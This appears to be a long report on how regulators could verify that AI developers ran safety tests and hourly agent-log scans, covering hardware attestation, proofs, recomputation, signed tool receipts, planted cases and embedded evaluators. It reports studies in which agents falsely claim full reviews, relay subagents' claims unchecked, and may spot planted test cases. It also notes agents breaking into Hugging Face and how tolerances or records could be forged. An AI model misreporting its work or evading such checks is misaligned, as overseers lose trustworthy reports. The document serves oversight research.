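A proof also doesn't show when the test was run. Song points out that such a proof establishes that someone has a valid computation, regardless of which machine ran it. A developer could skip the test all year, run it the following January and still produce valid proofs. The developer must therefore log and timestamp the test answers each Monday, though it can generate the proofs later.

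Anthropic used Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, to prove that FlashProve's protocol is secure. The company warns that its paper, the Lean version and the running code may not match exactly. The fast checking program has no formal proof of correctness, but it gave the same result as the Lean checking program on every test.

Some designs save time by checking only part of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits to a whole run of Llama-2-7B in 5.8 milliseconds and opens only selected values, whereas a full zkLLM proof took 388 seconds. Song also checks random samples, but of the ordinary floating-point computation, which avoids the need for an integer version. If a fraction σ of the computation is wrong, *k* samples all miss it with probability

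(1 − σ)*ᵏ*

Song's default settings are meant to catch a response when at least half of the computation is wrong (σ = 0.5). With 105 samples (*k* = 105), the probability of missing such a response is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. The probability has to be this small because a cheating prover can retry in private. Even after 2⁶⁴ attempts, the prover's chance of success stays below 2⁻⁴⁰. Lowering the threshold to a tenth takes 691 samples and about 6.6 times as much work. The design comes from one independent researcher and is at an early stage. A proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds. Song has not yet proved that this version keeps the weights secret.

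### Running the saved inputs again

The simplest method is for a verifier to load the committed weights, ask the model the saved questions and compare its answers with the saved ones. The verifier also needs the random seeds and all the settings from the original test. The developer has to keep every model version it tested, because nobody can repeat a test without the weights it used.

If an ordinary program scans the agent logs, the verifier can check the scan by rerunning it on the saved logs and confirming that the report is identical. A scan by a language model is harder to check because the same weights and prompt can give slightly different results on different machines.

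The differences come from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it rounds 100 + 0.8 to 101. A language model performs billions of such additions, and their order depends on the software, the hardware and how many requests the machine is handling at once. The errors are tiny, but they can change which word the model picks when two candidates have almost equal scores, and, as Solberg notes, one changed choice alters everything that follows.

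The verifier can avoid this problem by scoring the recorded answer instead of generating a new one. It feeds the model the question and the first part of the recorded answer, then uses the model's scores to check whether the next recorded token is a plausible choice. It always continues from the recorded text, so an early difference doesn't spread. This is also fast, because a model can process existing text in parallel. In Solberg's measurements, standard 8-bit software took 0.46 seconds to read 4,096 tokens but generated only about 25 tokens a second for a single request. At that reading speed, the verifier could read the Monday test's 400,000 tokens in about 45 seconds.

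The verifier then has to decide how much difference to accept. *DiFR* (2025) treats this as a statistical test between two hypotheses: either the provider followed the specification and all discrepancies come from harmless numerical noise, or the provider used the wrong weights, rounding or settings. The verifier uses a trusted copy of the model to score each recorded token, then decides from the scores which hypothesis fits better. To set the threshold, it would need to know how much honest runs vary on the hardware in question.

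*Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification of Nondeterministic Compound AI* (2026) sets a separate tolerance for each stage of a multi-stage system. A stage with a fixed seed gets a narrow numerical tolerance, while one with random sampling gets a threshold based on meaning. The verifier reruns a stage *k* times, measures how far each new output is from the recorded one, and accepts the record if the median distance is at most the threshold τ.

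More reruns don't help if the threshold, τ, is wrong. Suppose that honest records typically differ from a rerun by 0.10, that records from a substitute model differ by 0.15, and that τ is 0.20. A single rerun might expose the substitute by luck. With 99 reruns, the median difference will settle near 0.15, which is below τ, so the verifier will almost certainly accept the substitute's record. Lowering τ to 0.12 would solve the problem.

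A check that averages over tokens can miss a forged answer in a misuse test. Suppose the model complied with a harmful request, and the developer replaced its answer with a refusal of 200 tokens. The model would have been unlikely to open with "I can't help", but the rest of the refusal is likely once those words are there, so perhaps only three tokens, or 1.5%, look wrong. If ordinary rounding differences affect 2% of tokens, a test based on the average would accept the forgery. The verifier should also look at the largest single discrepancy, since rounding rarely changes the model's choice of token unless the alternatives were almost equally likely. Song's sampled proofs have a similar gap, because the default settings tolerate violations in just under half of an answer's tokens.

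Agent tests raise a further difficulty because an agent's behaviour depends on websites, databases and other things that change. *Threshold Choice* replays the outside responses that the original run recorded. The replay shows that the agent's later steps are consistent with the record, but it cannot show that the outside events took place, so it doesn't replace a second writer.

Recomputation doesn't show when the answers were produced either, and it requires access to the weights, which developers of closed models will be reluctant to give. One compromise would be to rerun a few weeks' tests at the developer's premises, on a machine that the regulator has inspected.

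### From the tested model to the one customers use

| | Hardware attestation | Zero-knowledge proof | Recomputation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the verifier needs | Manufacturer's public key; expected hashes | Commitment to the weights; questions and answers | Weights, questions, answers, seeds and settings |
| Does the verifier see the weights? | No | No, though Sable's proofs leak some information | Yes |
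| Can the questions stay hidden from the developer? | Yes | No | Not if the developer ran the original test |
| Extra computing | About 1% to 3% on well-configured GPUs | Roughly 40 to 95 times a normal run | At most about one more run |
| How to date the run | Nonce in the signed result, then a timestamp | Questions or seed from a beacon; timestamp on the answers | Questions or seed from a beacon; timestamp on the answers |
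| Main way to fail | Someone breaks the hardware's protection | The proof covers a different version from the one in service | The tolerance is too loose |

For a closed model, attested GPUs look like the most practical choice today, if someone other than the developer controls the machines. Recomputation is easier to set up, and it's the obvious choice when the weights are public or the regulator can access them. Zero-knowledge proofs don't require trusting the hardware, but FlashProve is a research prototype limited to 1,024 tokens of context, which is too short for most tests of agents.

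Evidence about Monday's run, however strong, does not show that customers get the same model. A developer could test the cautious model in a TEE every week and serve a different one on other hardware. To rule this out, the developer also has to link the model it serves to the model it tested.

Schnabl and colleagues include a protocol for this. A second TEE, which serves customers, downloads the test's attestation from the public log. It hashes the weights that the developer loads and shuts down if the hash doesn't match. With each answer, the customer receives an attestation that links the model, the question, the answer and the test score. If the overhead is really 1% to 3%, a developer could feasibly serve all its customers this way.

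The protocol also allows a developer to test a compressed version of a model and serve the full one, with an attestation that the compressed version came from the full one. The attestation doesn't show that the two behave alike. In the prototype, the 4-bit model gave toxic answers to 2.4% of prompts and the 16-bit model to 2.6%, but their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, were 51.4% and 58.9%. Part of that gap may come from a difference in context size.

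Zero-knowledge proofs take too much GPU time to produce for every answer, but a developer could prove a random sample. If proving an answer takes 72 times the normal GPU time, proving one answer in a thousand would add about 7% to the total. The developer would have to commit to all its answers before it learned which ones it had to prove.

The hash of the weights also doesn't cover the filters and hidden instructions around the model. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that publishes a policy naming the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt. The developer's policy for the Monday test could also name the filters, and the TEEs used for testing and serving would both have to match it.

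None of these methods can show that the test measures the right thing. Schnabl and colleagues' compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU when the software counted unreadable answers as wrong and 57.4% when it excluded them, and the hardware would sign either score.

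## When an AI agent carries out the check

Hardware attestation can show that a particular AI agent started work on a particular set of logs. It doesn't show how much of the logs the agent read, because the agent chooses which files to open.

Suppose the imaginary developer hands its hourly scan to an agent. The agent receives 40,000 log entries, searches them, and ends its report with "Reviewed all 40,000 entries, no unauthorised actions found". The same model chose what to read and wrote that sentence, and nothing in the software ensures that the sentence matches what it read. The agent would need many tool calls to read every entry, but it can claim to have done so in one line, much as the prison officers in New York could record a round with only a signature.

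Coding agents' reports of their own work are often wrong. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents with the records of what the agents had done. In 162 reports (37%), the record contradicted or didn't support at least one claim. Of 339 claims that agents took back after users challenged them, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. Many of the claims accompanied real work. One agent reported that a fix was running in production and healthy, but the health check had passed on the previous version. The same mistake in a scheduled check would mean that the agent had run the test, but on the wrong system.

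### OverclaimBench: five reviews, twelve models

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested the problem under controlled conditions. Their test suite, OverclaimBench, has five tasks in which an agent must review a collection of files and write a one-page brief:

- a security audit of a billing service (100 files);
- a security review of a company's computing infrastructure (100 files);
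- a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files);
- a check of mathematical proofs (240 files);
- a work plan drawn from a software team's backlog (519 files).

The researchers planted between one and four defects in each collection. They asked the agents to describe the scope of their review and put no pressure on them to cheat. Each collection fitted within the context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once) of every proprietary model. Twelve models each did every task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, which left 1,140 runs.

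A file counted as "touched" if the agent's tools returned at least one line that appeared in no other file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the final report from each of those runs with the list of untouched files.

| What happened | Runs | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
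| Agent touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Agent missed files and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Agent missed files and didn't mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Agent missed files and claimed a full review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Smyth and colleagues call the last two groups misleading. These groups make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs, ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. The classification seems reliable, since the judging model gave the same verdict all eight times for 91% of the incomplete runs. When its verdicts varied, they were mostly split between a false claim and an unmentioned gap, both of which count as misleading.

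Some claims were false. Claude Sonnet 5 reported that it had read all 240 proof files in full, but it had touched only one. Other claims were true but misleading. GPT-5.6-terra had, as it wrote, "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but compiling a file doesn't show its contents to the model, and the agent had never opened 85 of them.

The final report alone gives a verifier little evidence of whether the agent reviewed everything. Of the 988 reports that disclosed no gap in coverage, only 366 (37%) came from runs that touched every file. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it.

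The true gaps are larger because the definition is lenient. An agent could read one distinctive line of every file, claim to have read everything in full, and still be counted in the top row of the table. Of the runs in that row, 17.8% covered less than half of the lines, and only 19.3% of all runs covered every measurable line. For the hourly scan, "touched" would be close to useless if each hour's log is a single file, because an agent would touch everything by reading one entry.

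Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file (58.2% against 32.4%). The false claim didn't necessarily cause the misses, because an agent that skips files will miss what is in them, and the comparison pools tasks of unequal difficulty. Agents that admitted gaps missed even more, but their readers knew that the review was incomplete.

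An agent's admission of partial work or failure is more useful to a verifier than a claim of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a study in which coding agents built other agents, compared the builders' final reports with their records. The records contradicted nine reports in which builders claimed completion, but none of the 21 in which they admitted partial work or failure. The numbers are small, but agents have little obvious reason to invent a failure.

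Smyth and colleagues suspect that training is partly responsible, because a grader that sees only a convincing summary will reward it, but they didn't test this explanation. OpenAI has said it reduced false claims in an earlier model, o3, by rewarding it for admitting that it couldn't do impossible tasks. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. The researchers also caution that the percentages shouldn't be applied to agents' work in general, because they designed the five tasks to demand thorough reading, partly by trying them out on Claude Opus.

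### Splitting the work among subagents

An agent can pass parts of a job to subagents, which are other agents that it starts and directs. To test whether this helps, Smyth and colleagues ran six of the models another 1,200 times on the same tasks, requiring subagents in half of the runs and prohibiting them in the other half.

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs that touched every file | 43.0% | 67.5% |
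| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Misleading reports, as a share of incomplete runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports, as a share of all runs | 46.0% | 30.5% |

The last two rows show that subagents made the reviews more thorough, so fewer reports were misleading. But when a review was still incomplete, the main agent almost never disclosed it. One plausible reason is that the main agent relies on what its subagents tell it. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

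A developer has good reason to use subagents for a large scan, but a verifier can't treat their use as proof of full coverage. Among reports that mentioned no gap, the share from runs that touched every file rose from 48% without subagents to 69% with them, so nearly a third still came from runs that skipped files.

### Measuring coverage from tool calls

A verifier can ignore the agent's account and work out from the tool calls what reached the model. OverclaimBench does this as follows:

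1. Before the run, a program lists every line in every file, ignoring capital letters, punctuation and spacing.
2. It keeps only the lines that appear in a single file, so that each one identifies where it came from.
3. During the run, the software records everything that the tools return to the agent and its subagents.
4. Afterwards, the program looks for the listed lines in that output and calculates the share of files touched and the share of lines read.
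5. It compares those figures with what the agent claimed.

Log entries are easier to count than lines of code if each has its own number. For the hourly scan, a program can list the numbers of all 40,000 entries and tick off each one whose full text appears in a tool's output. The scan's heartbeat should report this count as the number of entries read. A search that returns only "0 matches" adds nothing to the count, although it may be a sensible way to look for a known problem. If the developer wants to allow searches, the written procedure should specify which entries the agent must read in full and which it may search instead.

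The count is only as reliable as the record of tool output. The harness usually writes that record, so an outside verifier should use the model host's copy instead.

High coverage shows that the material reached the model, but the model may still have overlooked the problem. In OverclaimBench, agents reported 83.2% of planted defects when their tools had returned all the relevant lines, and 1.8% when the tools had not. When the researchers gave a model a single file containing a faulty proof, it sometimes restated the faulty step correctly and approved the proof. It also claimed to have checked the argument line by line. A coverage measurement would still have counted the file as fully read.

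### Receipts for each tool call

Another approach is to issue a signed receipt every time the agent uses a tool. The agent can then cite a receipt for each claim in its report, and a program can check whether the claim matches the receipt.

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system of this kind called NabaOS:

1. The model asks for a tool call, such as a search for emails from Alice. The software that runs the agent carries out the search.
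2. That software writes a receipt with the tool's name, the time, hashes of the request and the result, the number of results and a few key facts. It signs the receipt with a secret key that the model can't see.
3. The model receives the search result and the receipt's number. It writes its answer and labels each claim by type, for example as something a tool returned or as an inference, and cites the receipt behind it.
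4. A checking program compares the claims with the receipts. If the model reports five emails and the receipt records three, the claim fails. If the model cites a receipt that doesn't exist, it has invented the tool call.

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 artificial examples in four languages, of which 1,200 contained a planted error. It caught 94.2% of invented tool calls, 91.3% of false claims that nothing had been found, and 87.6% of wrong counts. It did worst on sources that the agent had never fetched, catching 78.4%. The check added about 12 milliseconds and raised false alarms on 4% of the clean examples. The paper reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six types of error were equally common and their rates average 87%. Both figures are well above the 68% for the best alternative that Basu tried. But real errors may be subtler than planted ones, and the labelling in step 3 depends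 on the model's cooperation.

The design also needs a correction because the published formula for the signature omits the number of results. Someone could change a count from three to five and the signature would still be valid, although according to the text such a change would invalidate it. The formula does include the hash of the full result, so a verifier who had the result could still discover the change.

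For a verifier outside the company, who signs the receipts matters more. In NabaOS, the agent's own software signs them, which protects the developer from false reports by its model but doesn't stop the developer from deceiving a regulator. Figuera makes this criticism of Basu's design. The signature also uses a shared secret, so anyone who can check a receipt could forge one. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) avoids the forgery problem by using digital signatures, and it signs outside the agent's process, but the developer may still control the signing software. A regulator would be better off with receipts from the tools themselves, if someone other than the developer runs those tools.

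For the hourly scan, the company that stores the logs could sign a receipt for each batch of entries it sends to the agent. Suppose the receipts for one hour cover entries 1 to 10,000, then 10,001 to 20,000, then 1 to 10,000 again. The batches add up to 30,000 entries, but the agent received only 20,000 different ones. The checking program therefore has to compare the ranges as well as the totals.

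Receipts can't show whether an agent described a result fairly. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes receipts that link every claim to the exact passage meant to support it and to the sequence of steps that produced it. The checker rejected all 144 receipts whose structure the researchers had altered, for example by changing a hash, a quotation or the order of events. It accepted all 16 receipts with intact structure but misleading wording, because its test of support mostly counted words that the claim and the passage shared. A more careful test of meaning still accepted 7% to 9% of unsupported claims. The design also assumes that the software recording the run can be trusted.

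### Planted cases

Coverage counts and receipts show what reached the agent. A planted case, a known problem inserted into the material under review, tests whether the agent notices and reports it.

Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way. Real bombs and guns are so rare that airports can learn almost nothing from a screener's record of detecting them. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that many airports therefore project stored X-ray images of threats onto images of passengers' bags. Many countries require this, and airports also use the results to identify screeners who detect too little. Projection may also improve detection by making threats appear more often. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people find a smaller share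 of targets when only 2% of images contain one than when 50% do. AI agents may not respond in the same way.

Crime laboratories use mock evidence whose correct answer is known. Accredited laboratories must take proficiency tests, but analysts usually know they are being tested. *Blind testing in firearms* notes that these open tests don't look like routine casework and that analysts may behave differently during them. A 2009 report by the US National Academy of Sciences recommended blind tests. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center introduced them in six sections. The center's quality staff submit invented cases through the same channels as real ones, so each case tests the whole process from the arrival of evidence onwards.

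For the hourly scan, the company that stores the logs could insert the cases on the regulator's behalf:

1. The regulator prepares a stock of realistic problems, such as an agent copying customer data to an unapproved server.
2. Before each scan, a random draw decides how many cases to use, which ones, and where they go. The regulator publishes a hash of the list, combined with a random number so that nobody can guess the contents.
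3. The storage company adds the cases to the copy of the log that the agent will read. The original log remains intact, just as a projected gun appears in the image but not in the bag.
4. After the agent files its report, the regulator reveals the list. A program counts how many cases the agent found, and staff close the false alarms.

The number of cases has to vary, because an agent that knew there were always five could stop reading after finding the fifth. The developer's staff must not see the list before the scan ends.

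Suppose the agent reads 70% of the log and recognises every planted case it reads. If the cases are placed at random, it has a 70% chance of finding each one. Its chance of finding all five is

0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17

so five cases would expose the shortfall about 83% of the time. The table shows the chance that an agent finds every planted case, and so escapes notice, for other amounts of reading.

| Share of the log read | 5 cases | 10 cases | 20 cases |
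| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 70% | 17% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

Planted cases work well for detecting an agent that skips a large part of the log, but poorly for detecting small omissions. An agent that leaves out 400 of the 40,000 entries would usually still find all 20 cases. Counting entries from the tool calls is a better way to catch omissions of that size.

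It is also too generous to assume that the agent recognizes every case it reads. If it reports only 83.2% of them, as in OverclaimBench, an agent that reads 70% of the log finds all five cases about 7% of the time, and one that reads the whole log does so only 40% of the time. Requiring all five would therefore fail a thorough agent in most scans.

The solution is to judge the agent on many scans together. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* similarly recommends pooling results for airport staff and using a large, representative library of images. With one planted case in each hourly scan, a week provides 168. At the 83.2% rate, an agent that reads everything would find about 140 of them, and one that reads 70% would find about 98. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. The developer should first measure how often the agent recognises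 each case in a short extract, to avoid mistaking a difficult case for skipped reading.

### When the agent can recognise a planted case

The main objection to planted cases is that an agent may be able to tell them from real ones. It could then report the planted problems and ignore everything else. Airports have had a similar problem for years. Riz à Porta and colleagues describe projected threats that appear to pass through the heel of a shoe or float at an angle among neatly packed belongings. In logs, the equivalent might be a server name that appears nowhere else or a timestamp in a slightly different format. Rao and colleagues reported that some models can also detect when they are being tested.

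If an agent can recognise planted entries, how much this weakens the score as evidence depends on how it recognises them. If it has to read an entry to tell that it is planted, finding the entry still shows that the agent read that part of the log. The score remains useful evidence of coverage, although it may overstate how reliably the agent reports real problems. If the agent can search for a telltale format and jump straight to the planted entries, the score is no longer evidence of coverage either.

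The regulator can make planted cases harder for the agent to recognize by basing them on real incidents, copying the format of the surrounding entries, and retiring each case after a few uses. Before using a case, it can ask a separate model to pick the planted entry out of a set of genuine ones. If the model does better than guessing, the case needs revision. To detect recognition, the regulator can check whether the agent used its tools to search for features that planted cases share but real incidents don't.

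The most direct test compares performance on planted and real problems. *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation* (Monichetti and Snyder, 2000) sets out such a comparison for the US Federal Aviation Administration, using screeners' hits, misses and false alarms on real and projected threats. For the log scan, the regulator could have people re-examine a random sample of entries each month. If the agent finds 85% of planted cases but only 40% of the real problems that people find, its score on planted cases isn't a good guide to its real work. This comparison may take months if real problems are rare.

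### Two model verifiers and 24 altered files

A developer might instead ask a second AI model to review the first agent's evidence. But the second model can make the same kinds of mistake, and in tests by Dai and colleagues, AI readers missed many altered records.

Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026), in *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, tested this with agents that configure computer networks. Their system, EvidenceNet, collects evidence after a change and decides whether the job is complete. The researchers took six sound evidence files and made four altered versions of each, with one visible defect per version:

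- a snapshot of the network that was out of date;
- output from a command that wasn't on the approved list;
- an observation that a later one contradicted;
- a monitoring summary presented as raw output from a device.

Two models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, judged every file three times. Both accepted all six valid files and all 24 altered ones every time. A short rule-based program, written before the test, accepted the six valid files and rejected all 24 altered ones.

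Zhang and colleagues point out that the program recognised only the four defects they had planted, and that it isn't a general method for interpreting evidence. It could have missed a fifth kind of defect. They also say that a fair test of the models would use unfamiliar evidence that no exact rule covers. The experiment was small, and both models were weaker than the best now available.

Yang and colleagues got much better results from a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, when they told it what to look for. Astra caught 60% of unfaithful claims when given an agent's report, the record of the agent's work and a plain request to find such claims. With guidance based on the common types of error, it caught 87% and was right about 91% of the claims it flagged. Their task differed from Zhang and colleagues', so comparing the two results doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the model.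 The results do suggest that a developer shouldn't simply ask a model whether a report looks right.

EvidenceNet divides the work sensibly between programs and a model. Programs check everything that has an exact rule, including where each piece of evidence came from and whether it is current, and the model's approval can't override a failed check. In a separate test, those programs rejected all 27 files with evidence that was stale, substituted or from the wrong device, while a method that judged only the visible content accepted them all. For the hourly scan, a program should likewise check the entry count, the receipts and the planted cases before any model assesses the report.

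## Outside evaluators as witnesses

A person working in the developer's offices can notice things that nobody recorded, while a program can only compare the records of a check with other records. For example, if the imaginary developer rehearses the Monday test on its own machines, the host's log won't show it, but someone who works alongside the engineers might see the job in a queue or hear them mention it.

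In 2026 AI developers began to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside evaluators with nearly the same access as an employee. An embedded evaluator can be a witness in the everyday sense, by watching a check and describing it afterwards. A log witness only signs the state of a log and does not see the events it records.

### What being there can and can't establish

The main advantage of witnessing a check in person is being able to ask questions. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* cites Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks a million documents are no more use to an auditor than none, because auditors mainly need access to people. A log covers only the questions its designer foresaw, but an engineer can explain why three scans ran late, or mention that last week's test crashed and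 a colleague ran it again.

Being on site does little to help an outside evaluator establish which model ran, because the evaluator sees only a name on a screen and still needs a hash of the weights. The evaluator also cannot see what happens in another building, and one who works 40 hours a week is absent for about three-quarters of the hourly scans.

Even during working hours, outside evaluators may have too much to read. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI's offices. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they spent six days there and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.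 The reviewers therefore depended on the kind of agent report that OverclaimBench found unreliable. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, argues more generally that the tools evaluators use to inspect agents also need to be evaluated.

A witness can also affect the result. According to Krywko, the nonprofit lab Transluce found in August that models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI lab. A witness to the Monday test should therefore watch the questions being submitted, and nothing in the prompts should reveal that a witness is present.

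Finally, a witness may not tell the truth. At the New York prison, every count slip had two signatures, both from people who worked for the prison, and this didn't prevent false counts.

### The Gujarat experiment

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested how much it matters who chooses and pays an outside inspector. Large polluting plants there had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator.

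Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 plants over two years. They picked 233 at random for a new system and left the others under the old one. The new system made these changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid each auditor a fixed fee, so the plant had no hold over the money.
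- Technical staff returned to a random sample of plants soon after the audit and measured the same pollutants again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. In response, the plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average.

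Auditors under both systems in Gujarat could enter the plant and take a sample, but they differed in what they stood to lose by telling the truth. The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the plants got all the changes together. An emissions reading is also simpler to repeat than a judgement about an AI system, though the Monday test is fairly close to an emissions reading because it produces a number that someone else can check.

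Repeat measurements can deter false readings without being frequent. If someone repeats each reading with a probability of one in five, an auditor who files *n* false readings has a 0.8ⁿ chance that none of them is repeated. That chance is 33% for five false readings and 11% for ten.

AI evaluation had few of these features in autumn 2026. Developers choose their evaluators, and experts quoted in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* regard this as a threat to independence. Evaluators' financial ties to developers vary. KPBS's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that METR takes no payment from AI companies or their staff, apart from free use of the companies' products. METR discloses that this free use and its work on unreleased models give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with the companies. Accenture, a consulting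 firm that evaluates Anthropic's models, also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies.

The agreements that OpenAI announced in November also don't include repeat measurement. They give each of four evaluators a different subject, so if one makes a mistake or goes easy on the company, the work of the other three is unlikely to reveal it.

Evaluators also have little bargaining power. An article by the US public broadcaster NPR, carried by KPBS, reports that the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio agreed on five business days to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model before its release but got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies can almost dictate terms. He wants the law to require outside evaluations and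 set their extent.

### What developers promised, and what evaluators asked for

Outside testing was already common. According to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported independent evaluations of early model versions since the launch of GPT-4. But outside evaluators often received limited access and information, and little time, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

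On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies so that others could verify a slowdown in AI development. He wrote that evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" the same day. Later that month, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

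Evaluators soon said what such promises would have to include. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent. No AI developer owns or governs them or does other significant business with them, and their pay doesn't depend on what they find.
2. Each developer admits several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
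3. Evaluators disclose their methods, their findings and the limits of their access. They can speak directly to the company's board, and the company can redact only for a limited time and for a few listed reasons, such as security and privacy.
4. The company can't retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and funding continues after such conclusions.
5. Evaluators get the access of senior staff who do similar risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations. Customers' sensitive data may stay off limits.

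The letter contains no request for random assignment or repeat measurement. Its rule on pay would still allow a bonus like Gujarat's, at least in spirit, because that bonus rewarded accuracy whether or not the result favored the plant.

Apollo Research, a lab that studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, proposed a method in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The developer would state its safety claims, and the evaluator would try to verify or falsify each one, then report publicly. Apollo warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight when making decisions. It offers the principles as a minimum and bases many of them on auditing in other high-risk industries.

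Stating a claim in advance is also the first step in Zhao's method. It suits scheduled checks well because "We scanned every agent log every hour" is much easier to disprove than "we take monitoring seriously".

Anthropic announced the most extensive arrangement on 15 October. Six METR researchers received company computers, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic's staff may speak to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. The researchers can't access customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't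 reveal the redacted content.

METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Anthropic has two lower tiers of access, and SecureBio, in the lowest, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic compares the scheme to banking supervision, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is somewhat generous because a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't choose its regulator.

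### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced its own arrangements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. The blogger thezvi quotes the announcement and Apollo's terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | Subject | Main terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports, subject to redaction of confidential information |
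| METR | Misaligned behaviour (behaviour that OpenAI didn't intend) in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run; receives the run's monitoring records |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Model internals during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will also publish findings |

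ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying in the announcement that evaluators receive some of the same resources as its researchers, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. The resources each evaluator receives depend on its assignment.

Apollo's terms show how such an agreement could affect a witness to scheduled checks. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Suppose an engineer at the imaginary developer tells a witness that the hourly scan was off for a weekend in May. Under terms like these, the witness could publish the fact only after finding the gap in the records or getting the developer's confirmation.

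This rule is reasonable because employees can be mistaken and a published rumour is hard to retract. But it works badly if the developer also controls the records that would confirm the story. The witness would then need a second record that the developer doesn't control, such as the host's log.

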